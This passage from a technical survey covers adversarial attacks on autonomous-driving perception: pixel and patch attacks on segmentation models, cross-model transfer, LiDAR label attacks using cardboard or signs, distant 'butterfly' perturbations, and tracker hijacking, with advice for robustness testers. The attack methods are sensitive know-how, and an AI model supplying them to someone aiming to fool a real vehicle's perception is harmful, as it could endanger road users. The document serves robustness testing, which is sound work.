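The threshold at step t is 1 − 0.2e<sup>−0.8t</sup>, which is 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three. The reasoning is that segmentation models use a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so wrong labels at weak points should make neighbouring pixels easier to change. In a preliminary test, Song and colleagues found that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect.

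On PASCAL VOC, with a perturbation limit of 8, EroSeg reduced the mean IoU of two convolutional models, DeepLabV3 and PSPNet, from 76.2% and 72.8% to below 5% after seven steps and below 3% after ten. Ten steps of plain PGD reduced it to 8.6% and 8.1%. Cityscapes was used to test defences but not to compare the strength of the attacks, so EroSeg's advantage on street images is less certain.

EroSeg shifts its focus from less confident pixels to more confident ones, and TsallisPGD does the reverse. The difference at the start is smaller than this suggests, because TsallisPGD initially puts the most weight on pixels where the true class has a probability of 0.75. Neither paper compares the two attacks. EroSeg's order may suit a test with few steps, because easy pixels give quick gains, while a test with 300 steps leaves more time for difficult pixels.

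Both papers count wrong pixels over the whole image, and a mean IoU of 3% means that segmentation has failed across the scene. To find degraded masks, a tester should limit the perturbation to a smaller size and save the output after every step. The saved outputs show whether a pedestrian's mask first shrinks from the edges, breaks up or disappears all at once.

The tester can also aim for one form of damage. To shrink a pedestrian, they remove two pixels from every side of the clean mask, fill the gap with the neighbouring class, and use the result as the target. For the 40 by 100 pedestrian, this changes only 544 pixels, about 0.03% of a Cityscapes image. The loss must therefore weight those pixels much more heavily, as Metzen and colleagues did when they removed pedestrians.

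### Patches in street scenes

A patch damages a segmentation output by covering part of the scene, and it may also make the model mislabel pixels outside the patch. Only errors outside the patch show that it has disrupted how the model segments the rest of the street.

Two studies by largely the same group show how much this distinction matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues) places patches on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 2048 pixels. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) uses the same patch sizes but excludes the pixels under the patch from the score. Both compare optimised patches with random ones. The table gives mean IoU in percent for ICNet, which scored 78% on clean images.

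| Patch size | Nesti and colleagues: random | Optimised | Rossolini and colleagues: random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 × 300 | 70 | 58 | 76 | 62 |
| 200 × 400 | 67 | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| 300 × 600 | 60 | 38 | 75 | 43 |

With the largest patch, a random pattern lowered the score by 18 points in Nesti and colleagues' study and by 3 in the other. This is probably because Nesti and colleagues, who don't mention excluding the pixels covered by the patch, counted them as errors. The gap between random and optimised patches is 22 points in their results and 32 when the covered pixels are left out. Counting covered pixels therefore overstates the total damage and understates how much of it comes from the optimisation.

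A tester should exclude the patch area from the score if the patch is only overlaid on a recorded image, because it hides the pixels underneath from the model. A real poster is part of the scene and has its own correct label, so the tester can count its pixels, but in a separate score.

The attacks became weaker as the tests became more realistic. Nesti and colleagues optimised some patches at a fixed position and others over random changes in size, position and noise. The fixed patches did more damage on Cityscapes, lowering ICNet's mean IoU to 28% at the largest size, compared with 38% for the others. In the driving simulator CARLA, a fixed patch on a billboard left ICNet's mean IoU at 51%, the same as a random patch. A patch optimised for that billboard's exact location lowered it only to 48%. The same kind of patch had a larger effect on BiSeNet, another fast model, lowering its mean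 IoU from 44% to 31%.

They also printed a patch as a 1 by 2 metre poster and filmed it in a street. ICNet mislabelled a considerable area around the poster but not the more distant parts of the scene. Cost, weather and traffic limited the test to a few recordings.

Rossolini and colleagues also tried to replace one class with another, using two patches at once. The table gives the attacked class's IoU in percent before and after the attack. The "one image" results are averages over 100 attacks, each using patches optimised for the image tested. For the "any image" results, they applied the same patches to every validation image.

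| Attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk, one image | 96 to 81 | 96 to 7 | 97 to 0 |
| Road to sidewalk, any image | 98 to 94 | 98 to 37 | 98 to 12 |
| Pedestrian to nearest other class, one image | 48 to 19 | 56 to 30 | 65 to 26 |
| Pedestrian to nearest other class, any image | 76 to 73 | 85 to 70 | 89 to 88 |

DDRNet, a third fast model, mislabelled almost all of the road but still recognised pedestrians when the patches had to work on any image. The tester therefore has to try each pair of classes that matters for driving. The pedestrian results are pixel averages, so they don't show whether every mask became thin or most pedestrians were missed entirely.

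### Transfer between models

An attacker who doesn't have the car's model might build a patch on a public one. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such patches work on other models, using six fast convolutional models and SegFormer. They optimised one 200 by 200 pixel patch for each model, always placed it at the centre of the image, and tried every patch on every model with Cityscapes images not used in the optimisation.

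| Model | Mean IoU with random patch | With its own patch | Lowest with another model's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% | 89.8% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| ICNet | 65.6% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1% | 65.1% | 71.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% | 68.4% |
| SegFormer | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.0% |

Shekhar and colleagues optimised each patch on a single model. No patch lowered another model's mean IoU by more than about a quarter of a point, even between the three sizes of PIDNet. This is good evidence against simple transfer of such patches, but an attacker could optimise a patch on several models together, which the researchers name as their next goal.

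Perturbations of the whole image can transfer better. In 2017, Xie and colleagues computed one on a network built on VGG, an older image network. It lowered the score of another VGG-based model from 70.7% to 45.2%, but that of a ResNet-based model only from 76.1% to 74.0%. They suspected that different designs respond to nearly independent patterns, so they added two perturbations together. The sum lowered the scores of two differently built networks to below 5%.

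*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) improved the transfer of perturbations between models. At each step, it blacks out most of the image, leaving only small random rectangles, and combines the gradients from five such versions. The perturbation then depends less on how one particular model connects the parts of a scene. On Cityscapes, with a perturbation limit of 8, plain PGD on a substitute model lowered PSPNet's score from 60.6% to 41.9%, and *SegTrans* lowered it to 11.1%.

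The paper reports this last result as a "success rate" of 49.5%, which is the fall in mean IoU, not the share of images or objects that failed. *SegTrans* altered the images more visibly than plain PGD under the same limit, which may explain part of its advantage. All the models were convolutional, so the results don't show how well the attack transfers to transformers.

If a patch optimised on another model has no effect on the car's model, that is weak evidence of robustness, because a patch optimised on the car's own model may still work.

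### Ordinary objects and LiDAR labels

LiDAR segmentation gives a class to each laser point instead of each pixel. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, changed these labels by placing ordinary objects near the road. They searched for harmful locations rather than harmful shapes:

1. Record laser scans of the place from the positions the car might pass through.
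2. Add a few small clusters of points to the scans, with random shapes, to stand for the objects.
3. Move the clusters until the model gives the target points the wrong label in as many scans as possible.
4. Put real objects at those locations.

A new object can change how PointNet, the model in the road tests, labels points that the object doesn't touch. One reason is that PointNet combines the features of all points in a block of 15 by 15 metres into one summary, which it uses to label each point.

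The attack was tested on recorded scans, using five added clusters and no access to the model's internals. It made PointNet assign the wrong target label to 82% of a vehicle's points, compared with 62% for PointASNL, the most resistant of five models. When the aim was to change road to vegetation, the attack succeeded on 78% of points with PointNet and 58% with PointASNL. The attack was less successful when the same locations were used over more consecutive scans. On PointNet, its success rate for vehicle points fell from 83% over 5 scans to 55% over 30.

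In a car park, Zhu and colleagues put three pieces of cardboard, each at most 30 cm in size, on stands near a parked car and drove towards it from 20 metres away to 5. On average, 97.7% of the parked car's points lost their "vehicle" label. The whole car lost its label in 44 of the 47 scans taken from beyond 10 metres, but in only 12 of the 23 taken from closer. When two road signs and a small billboard replaced the cardboard, 95.8% of the points lost their label, but this fell to 72.3% when another car drove past.

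The laser still measured the parked car in every scan, so this is a labelling error rather than a sensor failure. The error is serious because the new label was "ground", and a system that uses these labels to remove the ground before it searches for obstacles will remove the car as well.

### What mean IoU hides

Consider an image with ten separate pedestrians, each 40 by 100 pixels, standing on the road. The road has 400,000 other pixels, and cyclists cover 40,000. The model knows 19 classes, all present, and its clean output is perfect. Three perturbations then have these effects:

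- Output A: every pedestrian's mask loses 2 pixels on the left and 2 on the right, and the lost pixels become road.
- Output B: nine masks stay perfect, and the tenth pedestrian becomes road.
- Output C: nine masks stay perfect, and the tenth pedestrian becomes a cyclist.

In A and B, 4,000 of the 40,000 pedestrian pixels become road. The IoU is 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.99 for road in both, so mean IoU is the same:

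$$\text{mean IoU} = \frac{17 + 0.90 + 0.99}{19} = 0.994$$

| Measure | A: all slightly narrower | B: one labelled road | C: one labelled cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Share of pixels changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Average IoU per pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lowest IoU of any pedestrian | 0.90 | 0 | 0, or 1 if class is ignored |
| Average boundary IoU | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
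| Signed area change | −10% for all ten | −100% for one | −100% for one, or 0% if class is ignored |

An engineer cannot tell from mean IoU whether the model has made ten pedestrian masks slightly too thin or missed one pedestrian completely. Output C also has the lowest mean IoU, although the model still marks the tenth pedestrian as a road user. The 4,000 wrong pixels hardly affect a class as large as road, but they lower the IoU of the much smaller cyclist class to 0.91.

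Rare classes distort the score of a single image even more. If the only traffic sign covers 50 pixels and the model loses it, mean IoU falls by 1/19, or 5.3 points, about nine times the drop from losing the pedestrian in B. Rossolini and colleagues considered mean IoU unsuitable for individual images and instead used the share of changed pixels in their street recordings. This measure avoids the distortion from rare classes but doesn't distinguish A, B and C either.

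Mean IoU is still useful for checking whether an attack works, comparing attacks on one model, and noticing general damage to the masks of large surfaces. Testers should not rely on it to decide whether a model is safe enough to drive with.

### Measuring each object

A tester can tell A from B by checking the IoU of each object instead of the average. The average is 0.90 in both outputs, but the lowest IoU is 0.90 in A and 0 in B. If the tester sorts all objects from lowest to highest IoU, the lost pedestrian comes first. However, IoU doesn't show the direction of an error. The shrunk and enlarged masks in the first table have almost the same IoU, although the shrunk mask makes a gap look wider than it is and the enlarged mask makes it look narrower.

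Signed area change shows whether a mask has grown or shrunk. It doesn't detect a mask that has shifted but kept the same area, and averaging it over objects can hide errors, because a 14% loss in one object and a 14% gain in another cancel out. The tester should therefore also record how far each edge has moved. The bottom edge matters most where the system estimates distance from the point at which an object meets the road.

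Boundary IoU compares only the strips just inside the outlines of the predicted and true masks. The figures above use strips 4 pixels wide. In A, the strips overlap poorly, so boundary IoU falls to 0.46 while ordinary IoU stays at 0.90. Boundary IoU is therefore sensitive to thin or ragged masks, but it is a poor overall score because its average is much higher for B, which has a missing pedestrian, than for A. The tester should count missed objects separately and use boundary IoU only for masks that still match.

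The same edge error also lowers IoU much more for small objects. Losing one pixel on every side lowers the IoU of the 40 by 100 pixel pedestrian to 0.93, but it lowers the IoU of a distant pedestrian of 8 by 20 pixels to 0.68. Losing two pixels on every side lowers the distant pedestrian's IoU to 0.40, which counts as a miss. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* finds that small objects are often easier to attack even where large ones are robust, and this geometry may be part of the reason. Boundary IoU doesn't help at that size, because the 4-pixel boundary strips on each side fill a mask 8 pixels wide.

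Annotators may also misplace an outline by a pixel or two, so for small edge movements the tester should compare the perturbed mask with the clean one, and use the ground truth to check that the clean mask was good.

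## Testing perturbations placed far from the object

A perturbation on one side of an image can cause an error on the other side. An attacker who can't touch a cyclist may still be able to put up a poster across the street. Dirt or a faulty sensor may also spoil only part of a camera image.

Two studies searched for such perturbations in KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a moving car. Doan and colleagues tested object detectors, and *Generating and Predicting Output Perturbations in Image Segmenters* (Bozoukov, Doan and Donyanavard, 2025) applied nearly the same method to instance segmentation. Both call the result a "butterfly effect".

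| | Doan and colleagues | Bozoukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Object detection | Instance segmentation |
| Models | 25 YOLOv5 and 25 DETR models | YOLOv8 and DETR |
| Images | 16 for each model | Number not stated |
| Search method | NSGA-II | NSGA-II and AGE-MOEA |
| Population | 101 | 25 |
| Iterations | 100 | Number not stated |

### Three objectives and a genetic search

Both studies score each candidate perturbation on three objectives:

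- Its size, measured with the L2 norm, should be small. Bozoukov and colleagues use a variant that takes the L2 norm of each column of the perturbation and adds up the results.
- The output should change as much as possible. The score is the clean objects' average best IoU with objects of the same class in the perturbed output, so a low value means a large change.
- The perturbation should be far from the objects. For each changed pixel, the score multiplies the distance to the centre of the nearest object's box by the size of the change, then averages the results.

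The search that both studies use, NSGA-II, is a genetic algorithm. It works like this:

1. Create a population of random noise patterns.
2. Add each pattern to the image, run the model and compute the three scores.
3. Rank the patterns. One pattern beats another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. Among equally ranked patterns, prefer those whose scores differ most from the others'.
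4. Make new patterns by combining parts of good ones and randomly changing small areas.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The search is a black-box attack because it needs only the model's outputs. With a population of 101 and 100 iterations, it tries about 10,000 patterns on each image. AGE-MOEA differs mainly in how it keeps the population varied. Bozoukov and colleagues found that it ran faster and produced more diverse patterns.

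The result is a set of compromises rather than a single best perturbation, as these invented scores show:

| Pattern | Size (lower is better) | Overlap with clean output (lower is better) | Distance score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.00 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 0.60 | 900 |
| C | 10 | 0.75 | 700 |

Pattern B beats C on every score, so the search discards C. It keeps A because A is the smallest, even though A has no effect on the output. Bozoukov and colleagues call their search successful partly because it reached a size of 0 and similarly good scores on the other two objectives. But a perturbation of size 0 leaves the image unchanged, and the best scores may come from different perturbations. To show a butterfly effect, a tester has to report all three scores for the same perturbation.

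### What happened on the other side

In Doan and colleagues' study, changes to the right half of an image altered detections on the left. The detectors missed bicycles, reported a phantom person and drew a bounding box that was too small. DETR was more susceptible than YOLOv5. The study tested 25 models of each design, so one unusual model is unlikely to explain the difference.

Bozoukov and colleagues show similar effects in segmentation. After they perturbed the right side of a street image, YOLOv8 lost the leftmost object and gave others lower confidence scores. DETR lost more objects in the same scene. In their conference slides, they report placing the perturbation on the opposite half of the image and list three types of error: missed objects, phantom objects and degraded masks.

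Neither study reports how often each type of error occurred. The examples prove that they are possible, but a tester can't use them to estimate whether a distant perturbation is more likely to hide a cyclist or create one.

### How a distant change reaches an object

In a convolutional network, each output depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. Stacking layers enlarges this region, but *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the influence of pixels within it often follows a bell curve, so only a fraction of the region has much effect in practice. On such a curve, a pixel two standard deviations from the centre has 14% of the central pixel's influence, and one four standard deviations away has 0.03%.

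Attention has no such built-in decline with distance. Each position in the image has a query, which the model compares with a key from every position. The better a key matches, the larger the share of attention its position receives. Suppose DETR divides an image into 625 positions, and a cyclist's query has a match score of 5 with ten useful positions and 0 with the other 615. The model turns a score s into a weight proportional to e<sup>s</sup>, so the useful positions receive 71% of the attention. If a perturbation leaves the cyclist's pixels unchanged but raises the score of one position in a far corner from 0 to 10, that position receives 91% of the attention and the useful ones receive 6%.

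The corner patch of Lovisotto and colleagues made DETR miss most objects by drawing attention away from them. This worked because the queries lie close together in the model's internal space, so moving one key towards them makes it a good match for most of them.

Ordinary gradient attacks tend to make little use of a transformer's attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through these weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the features they combine. On one DETR version, a corner patch optimised only on the model's output left mAP at 31.76. Adding a loss on the attention scores lowered it to 2.07, and using that loss alone lowered it to 2.05. A tester who places a perturbation far from the objects should therefore attack the attention directly, or the model may appear much more robust than it is.

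Tests on image classifiers by Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are less sensitive than transformers to a patch in the corner. A patch covering 0.5% of the image lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a convolutional network, from 80.6% to 49.0%, and that of ViT-B, a transformer, from 85.0% to 0.1%. The researchers note that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a convolutional network.

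Some newer transformers use deformable attention, in which each position draws information from only a few chosen points. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered!* (2023), Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary attention do not transfer to these models. They instead used one patch to redirect the chosen points to a second patch containing adversarial noise. Jayasundara and colleagues also attacked deformable attention and lowered the mAP of DINO, a successor to DETR, from 56.8 to 1.44. Because they perturbed the whole image, their result does not show how far from a perturbation its effect can reach.

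In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) suggest that duplicate removal may also allow a perturbation to affect distant objects. Suppose box A suppresses box B, which would otherwise suppress box C. If a perturbation removes A, B returns and suppresses C, even if the perturbation is nowhere near C. DETR has no duplicate removal, so this cannot explain its errors.

Distant patches can also disrupt convolutional detectors. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) optimised a patch covering roughly 4% to 8% of the image to suppress all of YOLOv3's detections, wherever the patch was placed. With the confidence and matching thresholds both at 0.5, it lowered mAP from 40.9% to 7.2%. These scores include random placements in which the patch may have covered objects. A printed version also worked in front of a webcam without touching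 the objects, but it had less effect on more distant objects and did not suppress those that YOLOv3 detected with high confidence.

### How far the effect reaches in segmentation

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, measured the effect of distance. They used 150 Cityscapes images, reduced to 512 by 1024 pixels, in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. The attack tried to give each vehicle pixel the label of the nearest background class. It could change only pixels in static classes, such as road and buildings, that were at least a set distance from any moving object.

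The comparison covers five convolutional networks, some with added attention. FCN uses a limited area around each pixel, and DRN spaces out the points its filters sample to cover a larger one. PSPNet pools features over large regions, DANet uses attention, and PSANet connects every position to all the others. The table gives the share of targeted pixels that were given the attacker's intended label.

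| Network | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The attack stopped once it had relabelled 90% of the targeted pixels, so the true maximum may be higher. At 100 pixels from the object, about a tenth of the image's width, the attack no longer affected FCN but still relabelled between 43% and 65% of the vehicle pixels in the three networks with the widest context. Wide context usually makes segmentation more accurate on clean images, so designers have a reason to accept this weakness.

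Part of the decline with distance may occur because a larger gap leaves fewer pixels to perturb. Moving a perturbation of fixed size to different distances would separate this effect from that of distance itself. The problem does not affect comparisons between networks at the same distance.

Perturbing a small part of the background can be enough to change how vehicles are labelled. When Nakka and Salzmann limited the attack to the most sensitive 5% of the static pixels, it still relabelled 44% of the vehicle pixels in PSANet, compared with 1% in FCN. They also optimised one patch for all images and placed it at the centre, where it covered 2.3% of the image area. It changed 60% of all labels in PSANet, 11% in PSPNet and 4% in FCN. The patch was not faint, as it changed colour values by up to about 77 on the 0-to-255 scale.

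Shekhar and colleagues, who also placed their patches at the centre of Cityscapes images, observed a similar contrast between network types. In their examples, the patches mostly affected nearby pixels in convolutional models, but in SegFormer, a transformer, "building" labels spread over sky and vegetation at the left and top of the image. They did not measure this spread, so the comparison is based on a few images.

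A tester can check whether a model is sensitive to distant perturbations by computing the gradient of a cyclist's score with respect to every pixel and adding up the absolute values by distance from the cyclist. A large total far from the cyclist suggests that the model may be vulnerable. A small total is weaker evidence of safety, because the gradient through attention can be small even when an attack on the attention would succeed.

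### What the scores leave out

Bozoukov and colleagues say that they count new objects as damage, but neither their output-change score nor that of Doan and colleagues includes new objects. Doan and colleagues therefore found the phantom person while searching for other errors. A search that rewarded phantom objects might find many more.

The score can also understate a loss, because two objects in the clean output may both match the same object in the perturbed output. Suppose two cyclists ride side by side and their boxes have an IoU of 0.4. If the model misses one under the perturbation and keeps the other's box unchanged, the missed cyclist still contributes 0.4, because the two boxes overlap. The average is then 0.7 instead of 0.5.

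Rosenfeld and colleagues use a score without these two faults. They pair the objects in the two outputs one to one and divide the total overlap by the number of objects in the output with more objects. If four clean objects stay the same and one phantom appears, their score is 4/5, or 0.8, while the butterfly studies' score remains 1.

Bozoukov and colleagues tested segmentation models but computed the overlap from bounding boxes. If a cyclist's mask loses half its pixels from the middle but still extends as far in every direction, its box and score stay the same. YOLOv8 and DETR both output masks, so a tester can repeat the calculation with mask IoU.

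Both studies also treat the model's output on the clean image as correct, so a tester with annotations should use them to check which changes are errors.

The distance score multiplies distance by the size of the change, so strong noise nearby can score higher than weak noise far away. A change of 5 at 300 pixels scores 1,500, while a change of 2 at 600 pixels scores 1,200. As Bozoukov and colleagues describe it, the score also measures distance from the objects in the perturbed output. If noise on top of a cyclist makes the cyclist disappear, the score measures from the remaining objects and may rate that noise as distant. Testers can prevent this by restricting the perturbation to one half of the image and scoring only objects that lie entirely in the other half.

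The pseudocode in both papers also contains a sign error. Pixels inside an object's box should receive a negative value, which would make the search less likely to change them. As printed, two minus signs cancel and make the value positive. The original software may be correct, but anyone who copies the pseudocode should fix the sign.

### Separating the search from chance

Neither study compares its perturbations with random noise of the same size. Without this comparison, a tester can't tell how much of the damage depends on the pattern the search found.

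A change to an image can cause errors far from it even if the change was not optimised to do so. Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted objects from other photographs into 29 images and moved them in steps of 5 pixels. Even where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, their match score fell below 0.5 at 4.5% of the positions. This shows that detectors can be unstable over long distances, but the pasted objects were clearly visible, so the figure is not a baseline for faint noise.

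If a search tries 10,000 perturbations, a fair comparison also tries 10,000 random noise patterns of the same size in the same area and keeps the most damaging one. If one random pattern in 1,000 makes the model lose an object, about ten of those 10,000 will succeed. Testing only one would probably show no effect and make the search look better than it is.

For a patch, the tester also needs to measure the effect of covering part of the scene. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) compares detections under an adversarial patch with those under a plain white patch, rather than with those on the clean image. Any additional lost detections then come from the pattern on the patch.

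If the search finds nothing, the model may still be vulnerable. KITTI images have about 1,240 by 375 pixels, so half an image contains roughly 700,000 colour values, and 10,000 attempts can explore only a tiny part of the possible combinations. A tester with access to the model should also run a gradient attack in the same half:

1. Choose an object on the left that the model finds in the clean image and that matches the annotation.
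2. Perturb only the right half, with a fixed limit on the change.
3. Run one attack to hide the object and another to shrink its mask. Run a third to add a pedestrian on the left.
4. Repeat each attack with a patch of constant size at several distances.
5. Record the type of error for each object, and compare the rates with those from random noise.

### Predicting which images will fail

Bozoukov and colleagues noticed that their perturbations had no effect on some images. They trained a small convolutional network to predict whether noise would corrupt the segmentation output for a given image. They drew the noise at random from the range covered by the search results, rather than optimising a separate perturbation for each image as in the search. They then added it to a training image and ran the segmentation model to see whether the noise corrupted the output. They do not say how large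 a change had to be to count as corruption.

The predictor had three convolutional and two dense layers. The researchers trained it on around 1,500 KITTI images and report testing it on roughly 300 others, once for both segmentation models together and once for each alone. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of corrupted outputs that the predictor identified. The last column gives counts calculated from these percentages for a test set of 64 images.

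| Predictor | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Counts that fit 64 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 and DETR | 100% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 20 correct warnings, 1 miss, 43 correct all-clears |
| YOLOv8 only | 90.0% | 100% | 96.9% | 18 correct warnings, 2 false alarms, 44 correct all-clears |
| DETR only | 94.7% | 100% | 96.9% | 36 correct warnings, 2 false alarms, 26 correct all-clears |

The paper reports 100% accuracy for the combined predictor in its text but 98.4375%, which is exactly 63/64, in its table. All three rows of the table fit a test set of 64 images, which suggests the set was smaller than stated. A set of 320 would also fit, but only if every count happened to be a multiple of five. With 64 images, the combined predictor's true error rate could be up to about 8% at the 95% confidence level, and it could miss up to about 24% of corrupted outputs.

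Bozoukov and colleagues conclude from the precision and recall figures that DETR is more susceptible to noise than YOLOv8. Those figures measure how well the predictor works, not how often the segmentation models fail. However, the counts support the same conclusion, since noise corrupted 36 of 64 outputs for DETR (56%) and 18 of 64 for YOLOv8 (28%). These proportions are the same for any test set size consistent with the table. The comparison assumes that both models were tested on similar images and noise, which the paper does not confirm.

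The high accuracy depended on test images that resembled the training images, which Bozoukov and colleagues chose deliberately. They then tried other KITTI images:

- On dark images, all the predictors performed poorly. In one example, sunlight contributed to a false alarm.
- In a new environment with even lighting, they report 80% accuracy and 60% precision, so four in ten warnings were false.
- On bright images from new camera angles, accuracy was 51%, precision 53% and recall 31%. The predictor missed more than two-thirds of the corrupted outputs.

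An alternative predictor, a support vector machine, reached 68% accuracy on the original test set. That is hardly better than the 67% accuracy of never giving a warning, which would be correct for 43 of the 64 images in the combined test.

Bozoukov and colleagues suggest using the predictor where the surroundings change little, such as on a train that always runs on the same tracks. A car encounters new streets, weather and light, so its predictor would need testing on whole drives left out of training. Neighbouring frames from one drive look so similar that splitting them between training and testing could inflate the measured accuracy. Even a correct warning would not show whether the model is about to miss a cyclist, detect one that isn't there or outline one poorly, so the warning alone would not be enough to determine how the car should respond.

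## Checking which errors reach the planner

An error in a single frame may not reach the planner, because the tracker can compensate for it. But if a perturbation moves a cyclist's mask sideways for three frames, the planner may receive a false position for two seconds. The tester therefore has to follow each error through the tracker and the other sensors, and preferably through a drive in which the car reacts. Most of the evidence comes from object detectors, so the boxes discussed below stand in for the boxes a system would derive from its masks.

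### Confirming and dropping an object

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual tracker. It runs a Kalman filter for each object, which estimates the object's position and velocity, and it repeats these steps for every frame:

1. Predict where each tracked object should now be.
2. Match the predictions to the new detections, usually by IoU.
3. Correct the position and velocity of each matched object.
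4. Start a new track once the model has detected an unmatched object in H frames in a row.
5. Delete a track after R frames without a match.

They cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. With these settings, a phantom pedestrian must appear in six consecutive frames before the planner receives it, and a tracked pedestrian must be missing for 60 consecutive frames before the planner loses them. If frames are independent, an attack that hides the pedestrian in 98% of frames has only a 30% chance of hiding them in 60 consecutive frames (0.98<sup>60</sup> = 0.30). At 90% per frame, the chance is 0.2%.

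Other trackers drop objects much sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings for Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, the older Autoware.AI, and a research tracker.

| Tracker settings | Detections in a row to confirm | Misses in a row to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, at 30 frames a second | 6 | 60 |
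| Research tracker | 4 | 40 |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 |

The effect of a perturbation also depends on whether the car was already tracking the object when the perturbation began. Suppose the model misses a cyclist in every fourth frame and the tracker uses Apollo's settings. If the car was already tracking the cyclist, the tracker never drops them, because each gap lasts only one frame. If the cyclist comes into view during the perturbation, the tracker never confirms them, because confirmation requires four detections in a row. The detection rate is 75% in both cases, so a tester should start some runs with the object already tracked and others with it out of sight. Similarly, a confirmed phantom stays tracked even if it reappears in only one frame out of six.

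*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study of commercial systems, found that many keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign from these systems therefore has to work at every moment when they could detect it. By the same logic, a phantom sign may need to appear only briefly.

### Why a shifted mask needs the least time

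An attacker can also keep the detection and move it. Suppose the car ahead has a box 100 pixels wide, and the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3. In this invented example, the attack lasts two frames:

- In the first frame, the attack shifts the box 50 pixels to the right. Its IoU with the predicted box is 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. The filter moves its estimate 25 pixels to the right and gives the car a sideways speed of 20 pixels a frame.
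- In the second frame, the prediction is 45 pixels off. A correct detection would still match it, with an IoU of 0.38, and the track would recover. The attack therefore hides the car for this frame.
- In the third frame, the attack has stopped, but the prediction is 65 pixels off. The IoU with the correct box is 0.21, so the real car no longer matches its own track.

Two errors continue after the attack ends. The old track keeps drifting until the tracker deletes it, and the real car is missing until the tracker creates a new track for it. With the settings that Jia and colleagues use, the planner receives a phantom car for up to 2 seconds and lacks the real one for 0.2 seconds. At 30 mph a car travels only 2.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, so the more worrying case is probably a parked car whose track drifts into the lane.

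Jia and colleagues tested this attack, which they call tracker hijacking, on 20 clips from BDD100K. It needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. The clips were recordings, so no car reacted to the false tracks.

A segmentation mask can count as a true positive in every frame and still mislead the planner. A tester can check for this by computing a box from each perturbed mask, passing the sequence of boxes to the car's tracker and comparing the velocities it estimates with those from the clean masks.

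### What radar and LiDAR filter out

A system that requires a second sensor to confirm each object will discard a phantom pedestrian that only the camera reports, but it will also discard a real pedestrian that only LiDAR detects. A system that accepts an object from either sensor will keep both. If the camera misses 20% of pedestrians and LiDAR independently misses 5%, a system that accepts either sensor misses 1% of pedestrians, and one that requires both to detect a pedestrian misses 24%.

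Fusion can correct an error only if the second sensor measures the property that the first one got wrong. LiDAR can detect a panel on a post at the roadside, but the panel's shape may not be enough to show whether it is a stop sign. An error caused by an attack on the sign's printed surface may therefore remain after fusion.

The protection also varies by type of object. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, ran Apollo with two cameras and one LiDAR in a simulator. The LiDAR detected vehicles at distances where it missed pedestrians. The cameras detected those pedestrians, but the fusion software delayed adding them to the car's model of its surroundings because the LiDAR had not detected them. The rule that filters out phantoms can therefore delay recognition of a real pedestrian even without an attack.

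### Stop-sign attacks that caused no violations

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector. One used RP2, the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and the other four used two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They filmed each sign from a driving lane at distances of 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured the detection rate in nine distance bands.

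They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly discarded detections at the measured rates. The remaining detections went through a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. They ran each condition ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The table shows how often the detectors missed the sign, averaged over the nine bands. The figures for the normal sign are calculated here from the published rates for each band.

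| Detector and attack | Normal sign missed | Attacked sign missed | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66% | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 44% | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 44% | 53.3% | 0% |
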